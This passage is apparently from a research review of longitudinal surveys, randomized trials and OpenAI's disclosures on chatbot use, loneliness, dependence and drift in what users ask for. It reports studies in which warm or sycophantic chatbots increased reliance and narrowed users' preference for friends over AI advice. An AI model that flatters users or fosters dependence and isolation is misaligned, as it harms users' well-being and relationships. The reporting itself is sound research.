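The two equations then apply only to the deviations. For Irene, c₁ now measures whether using a chatbot more than usual leads to her being lonelier than usual at the next wave. In the example, a usually lonely person has an 80% chance of reporting loneliness in wave 2 whether or not they used a chatbot in wave 1, so this version would find no effect in either direction.

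*Smartphone Dependence, Sleep Quality, and Suicidal Ideation Across Adolescence*, a six-year study, used this version. Adolescents whose smartphone dependence was usually higher also tended to have more suicidal thoughts (a correlation of 0.32 between usual levels). The model separates out that correlation before testing whether a rise in one predicts a later rise in the other. The researchers also let the averages shift after the COVID-19 pandemic began, so that a change affecting everybody would not look like a personal one.

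The random-intercept version needs at least three waves, because two answers are too few to separate someone's usual level from a temporary deviation. Even with more waves, neither version removes the influence of outside causes that change over time. When Irene's partner leaves, she might start chatting in the evenings at once but become lonelier only months later, after her friends have stopped checking on her. In both models, the chatting would then appear to cause the later loneliness. The random-intercept version also assumes that each person's usual level is fixed, which makes lasting change hard to handle. If Irene's chatting and loneliness both climb steadily for unrelated reasons, both will be below her usual level early in the study and above it later, and the two trends can look like an effect of one on the other.

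### Folk and Dunn's year-long panel

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports the most informative panel on loneliness and chatbots. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults up to four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih, half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and their average age was 40. About a third of them answered only once or twice.

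Each survey asked how often, in the previous four months, people had turned to a chatbot socially, whether for companionship, regular conversation or advice about a decision in their lives. It also asked how emotionally isolated they had felt and included questions about their broader sense of social connection.

In each wave, roughly 26% to 30% of participants reported some social use, and its average frequency did not change significantly over the year. This is evidence against a rapid general drift towards companionship among adults, but it doesn't contradict the gradual rise among long-term ChatGPT users who donated their histories. Because most participants in each wave reported no social use, the average is less sensitive to change among those who did. The question also combined advice with companionship, so Irene could have moved from one to the other without changing her answer. The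 people using chatbots socially could also have changed from wave to wave while the share stayed steady.

The relationship with loneliness depended on the measure:

| Measure | Did it predict later social chatbot use? | Did social chatbot use predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, more isolation predicted more use | Yes, more use predicted more isolation |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes, less connection predicted more use | No significant effect |

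Folk told 404 Media that the effect of chatbot use on emotional isolation and the effect of emotional isolation on chatbot use were both small and about the same size (*Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). If that is right, the panel gives no reason to think that either effect is much stronger than the other.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference between the measures to their stability, saying that chatbot use would not be expected to "reshape our whole self-image" but does affect feelings of emotional isolation. This is plausible, since Irene could feel more alone this spring while still believing, correctly, that she has friends who care about her. A measure that hardly changes in four months also gives researchers little variation to explain.

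There are also less interesting explanations. The two effects may be similar even though only one is statistically significant, because estimates that are close together can fall on either side of the threshold. A single question is also a noisy measure, and controlling for earlier loneliness with a noisy answer can leave some of that loneliness wrongly attributed to chatbot use, as in the invented panel. The finding that lonelier people later use chatbots more is better supported because it appeared on both measures.

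Folk and Dunn caution against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory. Exploratory work makes it easier to find a pattern that just happens to fit one dataset, so somebody should repeat the analysis on a new panel with the measures and model fixed in advance. Folk also warned 404 Media against calling the result a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

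### Weekly surveys over five weeks

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) surveyed people far more often for *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. Their 149 participants completed six surveys over five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to spend at least ten minutes a day discussing personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. The other 60 used the internet and AI as usual.

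Chandra and colleagues assigned participants to groups partly at random, balancing the groups on gender, mental health conditions and earlier AI use. This comparison is stronger than one between people who already use chatbots for support and people who don't, but weaker than a fully randomized one.

Attachment to the AI rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the other, a difference of 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 64). These percentages make the change sound larger than it was, because moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale is a 100% increase. On average, participants still disagreed that they felt attached. The attachment result also would not survive a strict correction for the number of tests. Of 20 comparisons between the groups, four passed the usual 5% threshold, and only the increase in perceived empathy would remain significant after that correction.

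Dependence did not rise along with attachment. The groups' changes differed by −0.7 points (confidence interval about −12 to 10), and about 15% of each group had at least one symptom of dependence at the end. This fits the earlier distinction between feeling close to a chatbot and losing control over its use. It is weak evidence that months of emotional use are safe, because the interval is wide and five weeks may be too short for a habit to become a problem.

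The exit survey is more relevant to what people ask for. About 33% of the active group agreed that AI was a primary source of mental health support for them, compared with 8% of the other group. But the researchers had told the active group to use it for such things every day, so this partly measures compliance. The groups differed less on relying on AI for important decisions, at 35% and 27%, and the difference in average agreement was not statistically significant. Comfort with seeking companionship from AI fell slightly in both groups.

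The study could not show how requests would have developed on their own, because its staff supplied the topics and repeatedly reminded participants that staff could read the chats. Someone like Irene might have left the worst of the quarrel with her sister out of such a conversation.

### Adolescents, students and companion-app users

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes longitudinal research on adolescents' mood and anxiety as "especially limited" and discusses one such study. That study, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), followed 3,843 Chinese adolescents from spring to autumn 2022. The share with AI dependence rose from 17% to 24%. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse.

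Those surveys took place before ChatGPT's release, and their definition of "AI" included voice assistants and social robots, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot that remembers months of conversation. With only two waves, Huang and colleagues also could not control for stable differences between people. Some teenagers may be more prone to both distress and heavy use of technology.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart, and found a more favourable result. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second wave were less lonely in the third, after accounting for their earlier loneliness. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. The benefit appeared among students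 with strong support from family and friends, but was not significant among those with weak support.

This does not directly contradict Folk and Dunn's finding, because someone might use a chatbot often without feeling supported by it. The evidence is also shaky. Hu tried the random-intercept version, but it did not converge, meaning the software could not find a stable set of estimates. The published results come from the ordinary model, in which lasting differences between students can appear as effects. Hu's figures for depression are also hard to reconcile. The average score barely changed between the second and third waves, from 12.39 to 12.45, yet the share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55% to 73%.

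A second measurement can change what a study finds. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), a Japanese study, covered 3,533 adults over six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice were lonelier, and their loneliness was linked to lower well-being. The analysis over time found no such indirect link between use and well-being. The paper suggests that the effects may be short-term, but lonely people may also have been more likely to seek advice in the first place.

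The year-long Character.AI panel offers the closest look at companion-app users. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the app more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later. Each standard deviation of initial intensity predicted 0.32 standard deviations more companionship use, after adjusting for how people had used the app at first. They describe the dimensions of use as reinforcing one another. That may be true, but the panel surveyed people only twice, and a lasting taste for companionship that the first survey measured imperfectly would give the same result.

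The panel also included a question about time spent with other people in person, which chat logs cannot measure. At follow-up, people more engaged with chatbots reported less in-person contact (coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17), and people with less contact reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues read this as consistent with chatbots displacing human contact. However, they asked about in-person contact only at follow-up, so they cannot show that anyone's contact fell. People who had always seen few others may have been more drawn to the app. The model also had no path from early well-being to later chatbot use, the direction for which Folk and Dunn found the more consistent evidence.

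A panel can produce false changes when the questions or the respondents differ between surveys. Zhang and colleagues first asked people to pick one main purpose for using the app, but a year later asked them to rate each purpose separately. The second question was better, since people often had several purposes, but the two sets of answers are not directly comparable. (The researchers also asked for a free description of the relationship both times, and those answers are comparable.) Average agreement with a statement about belonging in one's community also appears to fall, from 4.50 to 3.82 on a seven-point scale. But the first figure covers everyone in the first survey and the second only those who returned. People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to return, so some of the fall is probably due to the change in who answered.

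### Linking surveys to donated chats

A panel whose members also donate their chats could measure requests and loneliness in the same people. The dates on the messages would help show which came first, which was hard to tell in the Character.AI study because it measured later use and later well-being in one survey. Suppose researchers survey members in January, May and September. To test whether requests for company lead to loneliness, they could check whether members' requests from February to April predict their loneliness in May, given their loneliness in January. To test the reverse, they could check whether loneliness in May predicts requests for company from June to August, given members' earlier requests.

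The surveys should ask about a short, recent period, such as the past week, because the log can cover the months in between. A four-month gap is reasonable for studying lasting drift, but surveys that far apart will miss a bad week that leads to a burst of chatting and then passes. Short monthly surveys would catch more of these episodes, but they could also make people think more about their loneliness or their chatbot use, which could change both. To check for this effect, researchers could give a random part of the panel only the first and last surveys and compare the two groups' chats.

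*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) linked the two kinds of data more closely. People who already used AI companions talked to a generic "Study Bot" once a week for a month and filled in a survey after each session. The bot received the earlier weeks' chats as context. This gives researchers precise timing and a complete record, but only of conversations with the study's bot on the study's schedule. It would not include Irene's chats with the system she uses every evening.

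Participants should be able to consent separately to the surveys, the donation and the linking of the two, and to withdraw from one without leaving the others. Researchers also need a safe way to match records. Hu's students made a code from the last four digits of their phone number and their birth month. This allows only 120,000 codes, so in a panel of 1,200 we would expect about six pairs of people to share a code. If a student changed phone numbers, their records might no longer match, and anyone who knew a student's number and birthday could work out the code. Hu kept the codes in separate encrypted files, which helps, but random identifiers would be safer for records that include private chats.

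Panel surveys can lose more people through lost contact than through refusal. By the time of the Character.AI follow-up, about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment site, and Zhang and colleagues could not contact them. About 92% of the rest answered. Researchers planning a long study should therefore arrange a second way to reach participants before it begins, which may mean recruiting somewhere that lets them keep contact details.

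Refusal to donate chats is likely to be more common and more selective. Suppose 200 of 1,000 panel members become lonelier and their requests for company rise by 10 percentage points, while those of the other 800 rise by 1 point. The average rise is 2.8 points. If 30% of the lonelier group and 60% of the others donate, the average among donors is 2.0 points. Because the refusers still answered the surveys, researchers know how many of them became lonelier and can weight the donors to recover the 2.8-point average.

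The weighting fails if, among people who became equally lonely, those whose requests changed most refuse to donate their chats. Researchers could offer refusers a less intrusive option, such as sharing only monthly counts of each type of request. They could also ask all survey respondents whether they have had chatbot conversations they would not want a researcher to read. If refusers say yes much more often than equally lonely donors, the donated chats probably understate how much requests changed.

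## Experiments that assign, alter or withdraw chatbot use

A panel survey cannot rule out that Irene's break-up caused both her evening chats and her loneliness. Assigning chatbots at random can rule this out because, with enough people, break-ups will be about equally common in each group. Giving a chatbot to some people and not to others tests the effect of starting to use one, while giving people different chatbots tests the effect of a design, such as a warmer tone. Taking a chatbot away from existing users tests the effect of stopping.

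### A chatbot or another activity

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either text with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores helps, but the trial would probably still miss an effect of 0.1. A small effect is plausible, since the much larger experiment described by Fortune found an increase in loneliness.

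Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social connection tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it that way reported that it had a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. But the impact measure counted distance from neutral in either direction, so a larger impact could be helpful or harmful. Nobody was assigned to see Replika as humanlike, so this part of the study has the same self-selection problems as a survey.

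Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, gave 296 first-semester university students one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student, texting a chatbot called Sam that was designed to be a supportive friend, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Texting Sam eased negative moods but reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

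The peers offered more than messages, though. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began and that a third of the participants in this group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite you to a study group. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which limited how much Sam could help, but the peers faced the same limit and still helped.

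Two of Li's results bear on what people ask for. Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so the randomly assigned partner changed what people wrote. When the study ended, students with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by those with Sam and then the journal writers. Two weeks with a very supportive chatbot did not create much of a habit, at least among students surrounded by potential friends.

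### One chatbot design or another

The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned people to nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). They were to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial.

In the revised paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

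The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. It also reported that personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. The analyses behind these findings held daily minutes of use constant, although people averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Such adjustments can mislead when the assigned condition affects use, so the revised version's more cautious conclusion is safer.

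Participants decided for themselves whether to carry on after five minutes, so the finding about longer use does not come from random assignment. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events such as a break-up in the second week. A randomized test of duration would ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty, which is longer than even the heaviest user in this trial averaged (under 28 minutes).

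The "initial" scores for emotional dependence and problematic use were measured after a week of chatting, since people had to use the chatbot before they could answer. If a condition made people more dependent within days and the effect then levelled off, adjusting for those scores would remove most of that effect.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing template for a trial of request drift. The researchers controlled a chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector to Llama 3.1 70B made its replies friendlier and more relationship-building, and subtracting it made them cold and formal. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1.

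The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults and randomized three things: the strength of the vector, whether they discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again a month later.

People at first found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the month, warm chatbots still increased people's reliance by about 3 points and their sadness when the week's chats ended by 6 points. They also increased people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), and emotional topics increased it by 7.5 points. Neither effect was significant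 a month after a single session.

This is the best experimental evidence that a chatbot's design can change what people later want from AI. The trial measured stated intentions, though, and does not show how many people acted on them. The effects were largest for moderately warm chatbots, at a vector strength of about 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to about 0.28, so the result isn't confined to unusually affectionate systems. But the vector also made the model much more sycophantic, and flattery may account for some of the apparent effect of warmth.

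Some of the other results are less convincing. Sadness at the end of each week rose during the trial, but mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Scores could rise or fall in four combinations, so random fluctuation alone would put about a quarter of people in each. The comparison between groups is more informative because it was randomized. The researchers estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

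Memory mostly had no effect. It made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI as slightly more conscious (4.5 points), but it did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, or their emotional or social health. The null results were not due to participants failing to notice the memory. They rated the chatbot 84 out of 100 for remembering earlier conversations when it had memory, and 33 when it did not.

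Together with Google DeepMind's five-day trial, this suggests that memory alone does not quickly make people attached to a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about Irene's six months, because the chatbot's memory consisted of summaries of short conversations on assigned subjects, whereas Irene's holds her quarrel, her break-up and her work.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In the longest of their five studies, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day for three weeks.

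The study measured whether people would rather take a personal problem to their assigned chatbot or to close friends and family, which is close to a measure of isolating requests. People still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a quick response to the chatbot's style than a change that built up over weeks. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so flattery can shift this preference without personalization.

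People given the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues tested in a separate study of 1,099 people whether flattery leads users to blame the people they complain about, and found no increase in blame after a single conversation. That is mildly reassuring about Irene's sister, although Irene has had many such conversations.

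### Stopping or continuing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also interacted with more people in person and felt more socially supported. The average difference in time spent socializing was not statistically significant, though it grew over the two weeks. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

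The result is surprising because about 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than for company. At the end, 7.7% of the 14-day group's written responses mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Others said they had more free time or fewer distractions, so some of the benefit may come from spending less time on a device.

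This makes isolating requests harder to measure. Irene's spreadsheet questions in January would score zero on any isolation scale, but she might previously have rung another bookkeeper to ask them. Such questions may far outnumber requests that express a preference for AI over people.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer, while daily hours of use made no difference. An effect that builds up over time would produce this pattern. But the researchers randomized the break, not how long people had held their accounts, and early adopters may differ in other ways, such as working alone more often.

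The main result also needs repeating. The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found, and small effects that just reach significance often shrink in later studies. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who complied earned a bonus of $80 for 14 days but $5.71 for one. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably excluded the people who depended on it most.

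Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and reported using AI less than the other group. However, among the 326 people who shared their usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent. People may have kept up new social habits while going back to ChatGPT, or they may have answered in line with what they thought the study was about.

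### What the trials measured about requests

Most of these trials set out to measure well-being. None had a change in people's freely chosen requests as its main outcome:

| Trial | Could people choose what to discuss? | Outcome closest to a change in requests |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Yes | Whether people still used Replika four weeks later |
| Li | Yes | Empathy in messages, and who kept texting |
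| Fang and colleagues | Freely in three of the nine conditions | Behaviour in conversations, and questionnaires on dependence |
| Kirk and colleagues | From 25 topics in their assigned area | Stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | From 16 personal topics | Preference for advice from AI or from people |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, outside the break | Amount of use after the break |

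Measuring well-being is a poor substitute for measuring what people ask. Fang and colleagues found that people's behavior in conversation differed between conditions, even though the questionnaires showed no significant effects. Some of those differences must reflect the assigned topics, since a person told to talk about gratitude will do so. Zhao and colleagues came close to a useful test of drift. If they had collected the text of people's chats before and after the break, they could have checked whether two weeks away made people less inclined to hand over decisions to the chatbot.

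### A trial that would measure drift

A trial of request drift would let people use a chatbot for whatever they wanted, for months, and score what they asked for. It could work like this:

1. Give new users the same plain chatbot, without memory, for a month and record their requests.
2. For the next six months, give a random half of them memory. Independently, give a random half a warmer chatbot. This creates four groups.
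3. Score people's requests for extremity, dependence and isolation without knowing who was in which group.
4. Give everyone the same plain chatbot again for two months, and see whether the groups still ask for different things.

Step 4 separates a response to the chatbot from a change in the person. Suppose the shares of dependent requests among opening messages are:

| | Month 1, same chatbot | Month 7, different chatbots | Month 9, same chatbot |
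|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3% | 7% | 6% |
| No memory | 3% | 5% | 5% |

In month 7, memory accounts for a 2-point difference between the groups. By month 9, when both groups have the same system, the difference is 1 point. Half of the effect has lasted as a habit, while the rest depended on having a chatbot with memory.

Returning to a plain chatbot may disappoint people who had memory or warmth, and ignoring the first few days may not remove the effect on their requests. To check, researchers could randomly give half of each group the plain chatbot in step 4 and the other half a warm chatbot with memory, then compare people who have the same final chatbot but used different ones before. If those who previously had memory made more dependent requests with both final chatbots, disappointment would be an unlikely explanation.

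It is hard to keep scorers from knowing which group a person is in, because the conversations can reveal it. A reply that begins "As you told me in March" shows that the chatbot has memory, and so does a user's message that begins "You remember my sister". Scorers should see only the users' opening messages, with phrases that reveal memory removed where possible. Researchers can also ask human scorers to guess each person's group. If scorers correctly guess whether the chatbot had memory much more than half the time, the scoring wasn't really blind.

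The trial has to last for months because drift seems to be slow. In the donated ChatGPT histories, companion exchanges rose by only about a quarter of a point every four weeks. A trial the length of Fang's or Kirk's could easily miss a change that slow.

Suppose the share of dependent requests varies between users with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point effect of memory. They would need about 450 people with memory and 450 without. Adjusting for each person's share in month 1 would reduce this to about 290 per group, if those shares have a correlation of 0.6 with later ones. The researchers can use the same 580 people to test the effect of warmth, because half of each group has the warmer chatbot. If a quarter of participants drop out, the researchers would have to recruit about 770 people, which is manageable.

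To test whether memory matters more when the chatbot is warm, researchers would need four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size. No trial of this size could study rare, severe requests. Companies would still need to run memory holdouts to study those.

### Dropout

People who drop out after assignment can make the groups differ, while those who leave earlier make the sample less typical. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. In the worst case, the extra people who stayed in the 14-day group were its least lonely members. Removing the least lonely 14% of that group's respondents, to match the other group's response rate, would raise its average loneliness by about 0.25 standard deviations, more than enough to cancel the reported effect. Real dropout is rarely so selective, and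 an analysis that gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts produced similar results, but trials still need very good retention to measure small effects reliably.

Good retention is possible. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of the people who had at least one conversation reached the final session, with no significant difference between groups. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks. But people paid to chat every day may invent things to say, which is a problem for a trial measuring drift. It would be better to pay them for the surveys and for permission to read their chats, however much they use the chatbot.

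In a nine-month trial, some people will stop using the assigned chatbot because they find it dull, and more will probably quit the plain version. Once they stop, their share of dependent requests is undefined, but the number they make to that chatbot is zero, so researchers can compare the number across everyone they assigned. Some who quit will have taken their requests to another chatbot, so researchers should ask for those histories too, or at least ask people each month what else they use.

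### Risks to participants and other people

Assigning people a chatbot that might make them dependent raises an ethical problem. A reasonable limit is to assign only designs that people could already get from a mainstream product, and to explain before they join that versions differ and that one may encourage reliance. Kirk and colleagues gave participants weekly resources, a long debriefing at the end, and a button to end a conversation and report harm. Participants used the button only for technical problems. These safeguards suited short sessions over four weeks, but a longer trial would also need an independent monitor who can see the group assignments, can stop the trial, and must respond when someone appears to be in danger.

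Excluding people in crisis would be right, but it would leave out many of those most likely to drift, so the trial would provide little evidence about them.

Taking a chatbot away can also hurt people. When participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot, 44% did. Among them, 16% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–4% of those with the other versions. Researchers should tell people who have relied on a warm chatbot for six months before taking it away, and give them a human contact.

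A trial can also affect people who never joined it. If the assigned chatbot flatters a participant, she may send her sister a crueller message. If the researchers take the chatbot away, she may call a friend more often, which the friend could find welcome or tiring. The sister and friend never consented to the trial, and a survey of participants alone would miss the effects on them. With the participant's permission, researchers could invite a friend or relative to report how often the two of them talk and how the relationship is going.

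Such spillovers can also distort the comparison. If Irene loses her chatbot and rings a friend who is in the control group, both may become less lonely, and the trial will underestimate the benefit of losing the chatbot. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole workplaces or student residences to the same condition. This makes the estimate less precise, because people in one place tend to be alike. With 20 people in each place and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the trial would need nearly twice as many participants as one that assigned people individually.

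Assigning whole groups would also better approximate the effect of widespread use. When one person gives up AI for two weeks, they can still ask their colleagues questions. If a whole office has spent years asking chatbots instead, people may have lost the habit of asking each other, and a trial that changes one person's access at a time will not measure that.

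## What AI companies have disclosed

AI companies have the records to follow millions of people from their first conversation, and they could run memory holdouts large enough to study rare, severe requests. But most of what they have published describes a product's users in a single week or month, or reports test scores for a model's replies.

Six questions help in judging any such disclosure:

1. Does it count messages, conversations or people? If 2 of Irene's 200 messages in June are dependent, she adds little to a count of messages but counts fully as a person who made a dependent request.
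2. Does it follow the same people, or draw a new sample each time?
3. How long does it cover? One week in June would include the message to her sister but not the spreadsheet questions that show how much has changed.
4. What does the classifier look for, and how often is it wrong?
5. What comparison does the company offer, such as an earlier period, another model or people without memory?
6. Can outsiders check the result, for example by running the classifier themselves?

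### OpenAI's weekly figures

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

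The attachment figure covers patterns such as exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It therefore mixes dependence with isolation and leaves out much ordinary dependence. For example, it would probably not include Irene's request for a decision about the family lunch.

OpenAI reports both the share of users flagged and the share of messages flagged, which together can show how many flagged messages a flagged user sends. If the same labels produced both attachment figures, the average flagged user sends one-fifth as many flagged messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. If users average 25 messages a week, that would be five flagged messages, so the label probably isn't just catching a single remark per person. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the user figure counts only explicit signs, while the message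 figure also includes implicit ones.

OpenAI acknowledges in the post that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it gives neither sensitivity nor specificity. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, independently each time, and one flag is enough to count the user. It would then flag about 0.25% of people who send 25 harmless messages in a week, which is more than the 0.15% OpenAI reported. The real classifier must make fewer mistakes than that, make them mostly on the same few people, or need more than one flag, but readers can't tell which. OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's replies, so this figure doesn't measure how well the classifier identifies attached users.

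### The same people or new people each week

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into numbers of people. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people, whom the article described as "developing a potentially unhealthy bond to a chatbot". The multiplication is right, but a share measured in one week cannot show whether a bond is developing over time.

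Suppose a service has the same 800 million users all year and finds 0.15% of them attached every week. At least three situations would produce that result:

| | Same people all year | Each person flagged for four weeks | New people every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in any one week | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Newly flagged each week after the first | 0 | 300,000 | 1.2 million |
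| Flagged at least once in the year | 1.2 million (0.15%) | 16.5 million (2.1%) | 62.4 million (7.8%) |

The service could have a small group of people who show the sign all year, which would be a lasting problem, or a much larger number who each show it for one week, which would not count as drift.

If the same 1.2 million people showed attachment all year, that would not be evidence of drift, since they might have been attached from their first conversation. A constant 0.15% would not rule out drift either, because the published figure would stay the same if 10,000 people a week became lastingly attached while 10,000 others recovered or left.

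OpenAI could tell these cases apart by reporting a few more totals, none of which would identify anyone. These could include how many of the people flagged in one week are flagged again three months later, and how many users are flagged at least once in a year. For drift, the most useful figure would be how often the currently flagged users showed the sign in their first month.

### What OpenAI has published since

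Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new ways of testing models but gave no new percentages. It reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the share stayed at 0.15%, the growth in weekly users alone would raise the number of attached users by about 150,000.

OpenAI has disclosed far more about ordinary use. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the 24 files in the October 2026 release of OpenAI Signals, the company's public usage data. The files cover July 2024 to September 2026 and summarize a million messages a month from adults. Anyone can download the totals, and OpenAI publishes the full instructions it gave the classifier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) presents the most detailed part of the data,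 which sorts work requests from nearly 100 countries into 165 activities.

Signals samples messages and doesn't track individual users over time. It excludes anyone who has deleted their account or opted out of having their chats used for training, so it would miss someone who deleted their account because they were alarmed at their reliance on ChatGPT.

Still, the files allow some checks on whether requests changed because the mix of users changed. Work requests fell from 51.6% of messages to 32.2%, while the share of messages from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. That shift can explain at most about half of the 19.4-point fall. Even if users with masculine names had asked only about work and users with feminine names never had, the shift would have lowered the work share by 9.6 points. But users also changed in other ways, and people who joined in 2026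 may have wanted different things than people of the same gender who joined in 2024.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) comes closer to addressing drift, reporting that people have come to use ChatGPT more often and in more varied ways. This is plausible and agrees with the donated histories. However, if the averages cover only people who are still active, some of the rise would come from light users leaving.

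A leaked figure suggests personal use is more common than OpenAI has officially reported. Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that an OpenAI employee gave *The New York Times* an internal document that put life advice at about 15% of chats. Nearly half of those, or roughly 7% of all chats, were about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's 2025 usage study had put companionship and social-emotional issues at 1.9% of messages.

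The gap probably reflects a broader definition, real growth since 2025 or both, more than the difference between counting chats and counting messages. For 7% of chats to contain only 1.9% of messages, chats about relationships would have to be about a quarter as long as other chats, and there is no obvious reason why they would be. Without a published method, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right.

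### Tests of the model's replies

A system card is a document a company publishes with a new model to describe its safety tests. Since October 2025, OpenAI's cards have often included a score for emotional reliance. The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence, in conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. It measures only the model's replies, so it would not show whether users were asking the model for company more often.

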